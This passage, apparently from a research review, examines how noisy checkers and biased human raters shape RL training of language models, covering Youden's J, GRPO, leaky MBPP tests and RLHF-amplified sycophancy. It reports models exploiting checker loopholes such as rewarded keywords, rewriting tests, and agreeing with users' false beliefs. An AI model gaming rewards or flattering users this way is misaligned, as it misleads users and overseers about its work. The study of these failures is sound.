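Youden's index, J, is the share of correct answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a J of 1. Training on a group of answers subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which removes anything the rewards have in common. The training signal therefore depends only on the gap between the rewards for correct and wrong answers, and random errors multiply that gap by J on average.

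A checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers (a = 0.1) and rejects 30% of right ones (b = 0.3) has J = 0.6. Right answers earn 0.7 on average and wrong ones 0.1. If the policy is right half the time, the average reward is 0.4, so right answers score 0.3 above average and wrong ones 0.3 below. With a perfect checker, these differences would be 0.5, so the imperfect checker's training signal is 60% as strong.

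GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes this figure. The noisy checker's signal is about 61% as strong as a perfect checker's when half the answers are right, but only about 38% as strong when nine in ten are right. In the second case, a perfect checker gives nearly every answer the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it enlarges the signal. The noisy checker's errors keep the rewards more spread out, so its signal is enlarged less.

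*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of learning depends on the sign of J, the share of right answers a checker rewards minus the share of wrong answers it rewards. If J is positive, right answers become more common. If J is zero, the reward favors neither right nor wrong answers. A checker that rewards 50% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones has a J of −0.1 and trains the model to give wrong answers.

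In their idealised model, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker, but more slowly. The slowdown is greatest late in training. Once few errors remain, doubling the training time cuts the policy's error rate to a quarter if the checker never rejects a right answer, but only to a half if it sometimes does.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that random errors also lower the final accuracy when training includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The errors shrink the reward signal but not the penalty, so the policy stops improving sooner.

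The effect is easiest to calculate for a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In that version, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model's chance of a right answer starts at 20% and β is 0.25, a perfect checker raises it to about 93%, and the checker with J = 0.6 raises it to about 73%. If β were 0.025, the chance would end close to 100% with either checker. The loss established by the proof can therefore be tiny if the penalty is weak.

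### Experiments with random errors

Models have learned well from checkers with many random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP programming problems and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main runs, they reversed every result for some groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within 1 point of the 89.0% it reached with correct results. It lost about 2 points with 30% reversed, and the loss became substantial at 40%.

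The 95% confidence interval at a 20% error rate runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the estimate. Errors in individual answers also seem to do more harm than errors that reverse a whole group. When the researchers corrupted 10% of answers individually, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when they corrupted whole groups and 90.0% without errors. The 86.4% figure averages only two runs.

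Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and found, as predicted, that accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. Accuracy with errors did not catch up with accuracy under clean training in the time available. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. If J alone determined the result, the first two scores would be the same.

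Other results don't fit the theory. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 40% of questions and still trained Qwen2.5-7B to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed just 30%, which gives a J of 0.4 and should only have slowed its learning. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

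Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. The Qwen model may have already seen the test, since it could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Because of this possibility, a Qwen model's good result on an old maths benchmark is weak evidence that checker errors are harmless. Qwen models appear in 44 of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed.

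### Errors that a model can learn to use

A model can gain much more reward from false positives that follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which the models initially did correctly about 20% of the time. They added each faulty rule separately to a perfect checker and trained a new model with it for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of new problems that each trained model solved in one attempt.

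| Rule added to the perfect checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accept half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Reject half of all right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Reject answers that use a common maths format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accept answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accept any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
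| Accept any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The collapse in the last row happened even though the checker never rejected a right answer. At the start, the model got about one sum in five right, so a genuine attempt earned about 0.2 on average. An answer with the keyword always earned 1, so training favoured the keyword. The model also learned the habits that usually went with it, writing out a program and inventing its output instead of doing the sum. "Certainly" did less damage because it usually came before an ordinary calculation. Once every answer contained it, every answer earned full reward and learning stopped.

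Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by checking whether answers containing a phrase were truly better or worse than the others in their group. They then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the faulty rule. Phrases that were common before training and linked to worse answers tended to cause collapse. One such phrase appeared in 12.8% of the starting model's answers, and accuracy fell to 2%. Another had nearly the same link to quality but appeared in only 5.9% of answers. The model trained with that phrase ignored it and reached 89% accuracy.

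A checker's overall error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors harm training. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer false positives at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse. A rule that rejected every answer in English made the false-negative rate almost 100% at first, yet it only delayed learning. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and its accuracy then rose.

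The rules were artificial and the task was simple, although a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern in a shorter run. Similar failures have happened with ordinary model judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a run by Zhao and colleagues in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. In experiments by Li and colleagues, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

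### Training on leaky tests

Zhang tested whether the gaps in real test suites cause the same kind of damage. The study was preregistered, with the main analysis fixed before data collection. In each run, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps. There were five pairs of runs. One run in each pair used the original tests to set the reward, and the other used the much larger MBPP+ set.

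Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than models trained with the extra tests. On unseen problems graded with the extra tests, they scored 0.20 points worse (90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse). The higher reward therefore came from easier tests rather than greater skill.

Zhang also reviewed all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were wrong. For the rest, the extra tests were mainly at fault, because they sometimes rejected correct code or used inputs that the problem did not allow. Two other small models showed a similar pattern. The share of these false positives did not grow even when training ran for 800 steps, though the analysis was too weak to rule out a moderate rise in one of the models.

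These results are consistent with the collapse Egashira and colleagues saw. Their keyword worked on every question, and the models could already produce it. But the gaps in MBPP's tests differ from problem to problem, so a wrong program that passes on one problem probably won't help on the next. When right and wrong programs in a group both pass, they also earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and training did little to remove them.

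Wrong answer keys can do more harm when they match mistakes that a model tends to make. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang replaced correct answers with a model's own wrong answers, average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points with 10% replaced and by 9.8 points with all replaced.

Zhang's models were small, the runs were short and the programs were only a few lines long. A larger model working on a long task has more ways to satisfy a test without doing the work, and some models in other studies learned to rewrite the tests. Learning to cheat can also lead to wider misbehaviour, so the small loss on MBPP should not reassure developers who train larger models on long tasks.

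### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a checker that marks every answer correctly can train a model to guess when it doesn't know. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. In GRPO, "I don't know" gets the same negative number as a wrong answer whenever another answer in the group is right, so training makes the model less likely to say it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that right-or-wrong grading is one reason language models confidently state falsehoods. Their argument mainly concerns benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to training rewards.

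"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 75% chance of being right then scores 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average, the same as "I don't know", so a less confident model does better not to answer.

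This remedy needs an accurate checker. If the checker rejects 30% of right answers, a model that is always right would earn 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, and training would teach it to say that it doesn't know.

### Repairing checkers and their rewards

The most direct repair is a better checker. Xu and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy after training by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. But a more accurate checker doesn't always train a much better model. xVerify classified answers far better than a standard rule-based checker, yet using it as the reward added only 0.8 points. Replacing faulty tests can also introduce errors. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the replacement tests written by language models were defective and rejected the correct fix.

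Developers can also look for weak tests before training starts. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and recorded how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. These results predicted which problems would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. On the flagged problems, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. Repairing 18 of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives. The method needs a second, stronger set of tests, which many developers won't have, though they could write one for a sample of problems.

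If developers know the error rates, they can correct the rewards instead. Cai and colleagues replace the checker's reward r with

(r − a) / (1 − a − b).

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a pass becomes 1.5 and a fail becomes about −0.17. Right answers pass 70% of the time, so their average reward is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17, or 1. Wrong answers pass 10% of the time and average 0. The correction restores the correct average rewards, but it makes individual rewards vary more, and they vary enormously when J is close to zero. In GRPO, the program has to apply the correction after subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, because those steps would undo any such rescaling done earlier.

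Cai and colleagues also offer a version that needs only b. It weights a pass by b and a fail by b − 1, which are 0.3 and −0.7 in the example. Right answers then get an average weight of 0 and wrong ones −0.6, so on average the model learns by making wrong answers less likely. During training, the program estimates b by having a small model judge a random sample of rejected answers.

El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points on maths and 1.5 on code. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues' method gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward.

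Both methods assume that the errors depend only on whether an answer is right. When Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys that matched the model's own mistakes, the correction that needs only b failed even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method on false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

To fix some of these errors, developers have to change the checker or the judge. Li and colleagues searched for tokens that made a model judge accept wrong answers, then retrained the judge on them. Gupta and Joshi report that this retraining prevented all eight of the collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found other tokens that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

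Egashira and colleagues tried using the perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the harm from "Certainly" and from accepting near misses. With "python", they needed it on every other step, and in most cases the models kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

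## What human raters get systematically wrong

When no program can grade an answer, developers rely on human raters. Raters can make systematic errors because they respond to the same surface features, have no settled opinion to report, or come from a narrow group. Sometimes they answer accurately, but developers asked them the wrong question.

### Agreement, confidence and length

Checking whether an answer is true takes far longer than noticing that it sounds right. A rater in a hurry therefore judges answers by qualities that are quick to spot, including whether they agree with the person who asked.

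Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this habit in HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that crowdworkers had compared for helpfulness. GPT-4 then compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more relevant or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers used these features to predict the crowdworkers' choices:

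P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Each φ is +1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight that best fits the choices. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with the difference between the two answers' scores split into a contribution from each feature.

A single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by up to about 6 percentage points, from 50% to 56%, which is equivalent to about 0.24 points of reward. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone sometimes predicted choices better. Truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. However, GPT-4's mistakes in judging truth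 and tone affect these estimates, and a regression cannot prove that raters chose an answer because it agreed with the user.

Agreeing with a user is often correct, as when the user says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore recorded whether each user's claim was valid. They used a language model to place the answers in three sets of human comparisons on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 answers that three researchers also checked, the model matched the majority's judgment of whether agreement was inappropriate 92% of the time.

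| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. These preferences are modest, and in HH-RLHF the gap was much larger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. The Chatbot Arena results are more worrying, because the agreeable answer had a large advantage there when users made an invalid claim about right and wrong or about their dealings with other people.

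Differences between the raters may be part of the explanation. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users on an open website, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a study of diverse values. But the datasets also contain different questions and different pairs of answers, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the raters. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

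A confident tone can mislead raters about the facts. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave five language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously and uncertainly. Separate groups of crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 answers, rated the answers' quality and rated how assertive they sounded. The researchers then checked 300 examples of each error type themselves.

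The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the answer sounded assertive. They reported more factual errors in the hesitant answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own checks found fewer. The hesitant answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but that figure is harder to interpret because good answers may also tend to sound assertive.

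In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with errors marked by other crowdworkers. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The crowdworkers also saw some answers that belonged to a different question, which they rightly marked as irrelevant. But they also marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though whether an answer contradicts itself doesn't depend on the question. A poor first impression seems to have influenced their other judgments. The language models in these experiments are old, but the findings are about the human raters.

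*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the longer answer won 55.7% of the time in WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. The figure was 59.6% for the technical site Stack Exchange, where the labels came from users' upvotes.

A longer answer may contain more useful information, so not all of this preference is error. But the reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on WebGPT predicted only 61.5% of choices correctly, and always picking the longer answer would give about half of that model's improvement over random guessing. When a model can learn little from the labels about which answer is better, even a slight preference for length can make up a large share of what it learns.

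### Ratings without a settled opinion

These experiments assume that raters have a preference, even if the wrong things influence it. Survey researchers have long doubted this. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related on several issues. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply this idea to training labels. They searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, for cases where one person had scored exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once. In 44 cases the scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers sorted them into four types:

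- A **non-attitude** is a rating from someone who has no preference to report. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This type made up 57% of the cases.
- A **constructed preference** is put together on the spot from whatever stands out at the time. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced once and evasive the other time. These were 32% of cases.
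- A **measurement artifact** comes from a faulty question or a misunderstanding of the task. One chatbot merely repeated the user's words, and the same rater gave it 47 and 1. These were 9%.
- A **genuine preference** reflects what the person values, although it may not be fully formed. Only one case fell into this group.

The percentages apply only to cases the researchers selected because raters had contradicted themselves, not to PRISM as a whole. The researchers also judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about each answer, and another team might have judged some answers differently. It is less clear how common such contradictions are. When the same person scored two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs in the main analysis, but in 54.9% of pairs in an appendix check that used a much larger pool.

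In the second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues chose three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent except in wording. In 16.7% of the comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request that included the phrase "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

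If a developer pooled the ratings, some of these contradictions would nearly cancel out and others would remain. Between two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22.2% of raters changed their scores by a large amount, but the averages were close (48.2 and 49.3) because the changes went in both directions. For the reactor prompts, 24.2% of raters made large changes, and the averages differed (79.6 and 64.7) because the wording moved many people's scores in the same direction. Some of that difference may be sound judgment, since ignoring alarms may really be worse than suppressing a shutdown.

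Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. Ghafouri and colleagues measured consistency by comparing how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, such as self-harm or privacy, with how much they varied within random groups of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as the shift produced by filtering out inconsistent raters, but removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by less.

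The paper also reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes repeatedly sampling five raters and counting a prompt as harmful if most of them score it above 50. Sampling only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 prompts, and sampling only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure also needs care because one half is stricter than the other, and using either half alone would change the verdict on some prompts near the threshold.

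The choice of raters clearly affects the labels, but stricter labels are not necessarily better, because a rater can consistently apply a mistaken rule. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

Consistency checks also fail when raters understand a question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each could give the same ratings as before when asked again a month later, so no number of repeated ratings would reveal the problem. A reward model trained on all three would learn a blend of their answers to different questions.

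### Who the raters are

Raters' beliefs affect labels even when everyone answers the same question. Sap and colleagues (2022), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two online studies of toxicity ratings, one with 641 people who rated the same small set of posts and one with 173 people who rated a wider range. They also asked participants about their politics and their beliefs about race. More conservative participants, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

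A filter trained on such labels could therefore leave up abuse aimed at Black users and remove their harmless posts. The extent of both errors would depend on which raters the developer happened to hire. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, cite a study by Santy and colleagues which found that language datasets and models agree disproportionately with people who are Western, white, college-educated and younger.

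Developers probably can't identify unreliable raters by asking about their background. Using the PluriHarms data, Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict how inconsistent 97 raters were from their race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures. These traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Background may influence which posts a person finds harmful without influencing how consistently that person rates them.

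### Disagreement in values and disagreement through error

Suppose raters compare a blunt joke about religion with a gentler one, and 60% always prefer the blunt joke while 40% always prefer the gentle one. A reward model trained on their choices will score the blunt joke about 0.41 points higher. It would learn the same gap if every rater were undecided and picked the blunt joke six times in ten. The scores therefore don't show that, in the first case, four raters in ten firmly disagree with the majority.

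If a minority of raters makes a factual mistake, such as preferring the wrong answer to a sum, overruling them loses nothing, because they have no competing interest that the model ought to respect. When raters disagree about a joke, there may be no fact that would settle the matter, and calling the minority's labels noise gives the majority its way. A developer could instead keep the raters' judgments separate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe work by Davani and colleagues in which models that preserved individual raters' views could outperform majority voting on subjective tasks. Jury learning, proposed by Gordon and colleagues, also keeps dissenting views instead of absorbing them into one majority label.

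Preserving every disagreement would also preserve the judgments of people who see nothing wrong with anti-Black abuse, and someone still has to decide whose views the model follows. Developers who keep the judgments separate at least have to make that decision openly, whereas with a simple majority vote it depends on who happened to sign up as a rater.

One way to distinguish a rater's mistake from a difference in judgement is to ask what would change the rater's mind. A rater who marked a phrase in African American English as a threat because he misread it should withdraw the label once he learns what it means, but one who understands the phrase and still finds it offensive probably won't. If raters disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently, the remedy is to rewrite the instructions. Building a personalised model for each interpretation would preserve a misunderstanding that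 clearer instructions could have removed.

### Accurate labels for the wrong thing

A correctly recorded label can also mislead. In the standard example, American hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients for extra care, such as more time with nurses. The program was meant to find the sickest patients, but its developers trained it on insurance records to predict each patient's cost in the following year, because cost is easy to measure and sick people usually cost more.

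*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records. The algorithm did not use race. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, so a developer who tested it against the cost labels it was trained on would have found no bias.

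Black patients cost about $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. Scores based on cost therefore understated how sick Black patients were. Among patients with scores at the threshold for automatic enrolment, the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, about 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8.

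The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. They worked with the program's manufacturer on a version that combined health and cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and this version reduced that gap by 84%.

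The mistake was treating cost as a measure of need. The bills were accurate, so more careful record-keeping would not have helped. Developers of chat assistants take a similar risk when they use upvotes or a thumbs-up as a label for quality. Both record whether a reader was pleased, and a reader may be pleased by a wrong answer.

### Why majority votes leave shared mistakes in place

Developers often collect several labels for each item and keep the majority's choice. This works very well when raters' mistakes are independent of one another. If five raters are each wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them mislabel the same item, which happens 5.8% of the time.

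Suppose one pair of answers in five contains a confidently stated falsehood that leads each rater to pick the wrong answer 80% of the time, and raters are wrong on only 5% of the other pairs. Each rater is then wrong 20% of the time overall, since 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 5% = 20%.

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is wrong | 20% | 20% |
| Majority of 5 is wrong | 5.8% | 18.9% |
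| Majority of 15 is wrong | 0.4% | 19.9% |
| Two raters agree with each other | 68% | 86% |

Voting removes occasional slips on the easy pairs, but it makes the wrong choice almost certain on the difficult ones. With 15 raters, the majority is wrong on nearly all pairs that contain a confident falsehood. The last row shows that agreement scores, which many developers use to measure label quality, can be misleading. Raters with a shared weakness agree more often than raters who make independent mistakes, so the worse set of majority labels would look more reliable.

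In quality checks for Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, crowdworkers scored deliberately mismatched answers lower more than 97% of the time, which suggests that nearly all of them were paying attention. Their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered good. In the second experiment, which had a similar set-up, an assertive tone still led crowdworkers to overlook false statements.

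Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who write about how stressful working conditions affect raters, point out that a bias can survive averaging even when raters judge independently, as long as their judgments lean in the same direction. If the raters also tend to be wrong on the same items, each additional rater contributes less new information.

A second measurement can expose such errors if it isn't prone to them too. Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with medical records, and Hosking and colleagues checked the facts themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers' marks. Asking more people the same question would not have revealed either problem.

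## How biased comparisons become biased behaviour

Suppose raters favour answers that agree with the user, because agreement is pleasant or because they share the user's mistake. A chat assistant then becomes sycophantic, agreeing with users at the expense of truth. This happens in two steps. First, the reward model learns from the raters' comparisons to score agreement higher. Then training on those scores makes the assistant agree more often. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mathematics of both steps in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. This section starts with the second step because it is simpler.

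### How training changes the frequency of a habit

When developers train a policy to earn a high reward but penalise KL divergence from the starting model, the ideal result has a simple form:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x).

The new probability of an answer is its starting probability times the exponential of β times its reward, divided by Z(x), which makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. β now measures optimisation pressure and equals 1 divided by the strength of the KL penalty. If one answer scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its frequency relative to the other by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 148 when β is 5. Real training only approximates this formula.

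Now let g be 1 for answers that show some habit, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 for the rest. Shapira and colleagues prove that

new rate of the habit − starting rate = Cov(g, e^(β·r)) / Z(x).

The covariance runs over the starting model's own answers. It is positive if answers with the habit have a higher average value of e^(β·r) than answers without it, whatever the reason for their higher scores. Under weak pressure, e^(β·r) is close to 1 + β·r, and the condition becomes a comparison of two averages:

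reward gap = average reward of agreeing answers − average reward of correcting answers.

If the gap is positive, a little training makes agreement more common. How much more depends on how often the starting model agrees. Training that would raise agreement from 30% to 76% would raise it from 0.1% to only about 0.8%, so a model that already corrects nearly every false belief would still rarely be sycophantic.

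Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, multiplying an answer's probability by N · U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. With 16 samples, the highest-scoring answer becomes 16 times as likely, while one with an average score almost disappears. A habit therefore spreads if it is common among the top-scoring answers.

### From raters' choices to the reward gap

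A reward model learns how agreement compares with correction from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects the mistake. Shapira and colleagues summarise the raters' bias on a prompt as

B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)],

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. The quantity inside the average is the log-odds, which is zero for an even split. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model fits them perfectly, each log-odds equals the difference between the two answers' scores, so B(x) equals the reward gap.

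This bias favours whichever side the user takes. It can occur both with a user who thinks a tax cut will pay for itself and with one who thinks it won't, so collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief, but they did not test this.

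Raters can choose agreement most of the time and still produce a negative gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible, and raters choose them over a correction 60% of the time. The other one in ten is absurd, and raters choose it over a correction 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons. The log-odds are 0.41 for the plausible answers and −4.60 for the absurd ones, so the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. It is negative because raters reject the absurd answers much more strongly than they favour the plausible ones.

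The average gap reliably predicts only the first effects of training, so agreement can still rise even when the gap is negative. If all the corrections have the same score, agreement falls only while β is below about 0.1. Beyond that, training mostly removes the absurd answers and makes the plausible ones more common, and at β = 5 it raises agreement from 30% to about 75%. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite case, where the average gap is positive but a few outstanding corrections make agreement fall under strong pressure.

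Reward models don't fit raters' choices perfectly. If the raters' and the model's probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between 10% and 90%, and the model's differ from the raters' by an average of 2 percentage points, the theory guarantees a positive gap only when B(x) exceeds about 0.22. Raters would produce roughly that value of B(x) if they chose agreement 55% of the time.

### Random flips and missed mistakes

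The formulas let us compare a random error with a systematic one. Suppose that on some question, well-informed raters choose the correct answer over the agreeable one 80% of the time, so the log-odds of choosing the correct answer are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. In one flawed dataset, 20% of the labels flip at random. In another, raters miss the user's mistake in half of the comparisons and choose the agreeable answer whenever they miss it. The starting model gives the agreeable answer 30% of the time.

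| Labels | Correct answer chosen | Log-odds for the correct answer | Agreeable answers after training, β = 1 | Agreeable answers after training, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed raters | 80% | 1.39 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 20% flipped at random | 68% | 0.75 | 17% | 1% |
| Mistake missed in half of comparisons | 40% | −0.41 | 39% | 76% |

Random label flips still leave the correct answer with the higher reward, so training removes most of the agreeable answers, and stronger optimisation removes more. But when labellers miss mistakes, the agreeable answer gets the higher reward, and stronger optimisation makes the policy worse. In that case, training at β = 5 multiplies the odds of an agreeable answer by e^(5 × 0.41), or about 7.6, raising them from 0.43 to 3.25.

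The direction of the errors matters more here than their number. The missed mistakes do change more labels, 40% instead of 20%. But flipping 40% of the labels at random would still leave the correct answer ahead, with 56% of the choices, and training at β = 5 would cut agreeable answers to about 11%.

Collecting more comparisons from the raters who miss mistakes does not help. The chance that most of their choices favour the correct answer is about 17% with ten comparisons and below 2% with a hundred.

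### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap on prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or challenges the assistant's first reply ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. They then scored all 128 with public reward models that other developers had trained on human comparisons.

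Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher for challenges than for suggestions, and similar for reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Correcting answers therefore scored higher on most prompts, and training should make a policy less sycophantic on those prompts.

They next tested whether the sign of the gap predicted how selection would affect agreement. A second language model answered the same questions, and a reward model picked the best of N answers. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts with a positive gap and less common on those with a negative one. The result is less surprising because the same reward model had measured the gaps, although it had done so on a different model's answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after its developers had trained it with RLHF than before.

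The 30–40% figure may partly reflect a preference for a certain tone or length, which Shapira and colleagues did not control for. The instructions to agree also told the model not to admit that the user could be wrong, so agreeing answers may have sounded more confident or encouraging. At least one question asked for a favourite colour, where agreeing with the user's guess is hardly an error. The reward models are also small and old compared with those the leading companies use, so the figure is weak evidence about current assistants.

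### A penalty that stops the increase

If the reward favours agreement by a known amount, a developer can subtract that amount. Shapira and colleagues look for the policy that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result but agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that ordinary training finds it if the reward becomes

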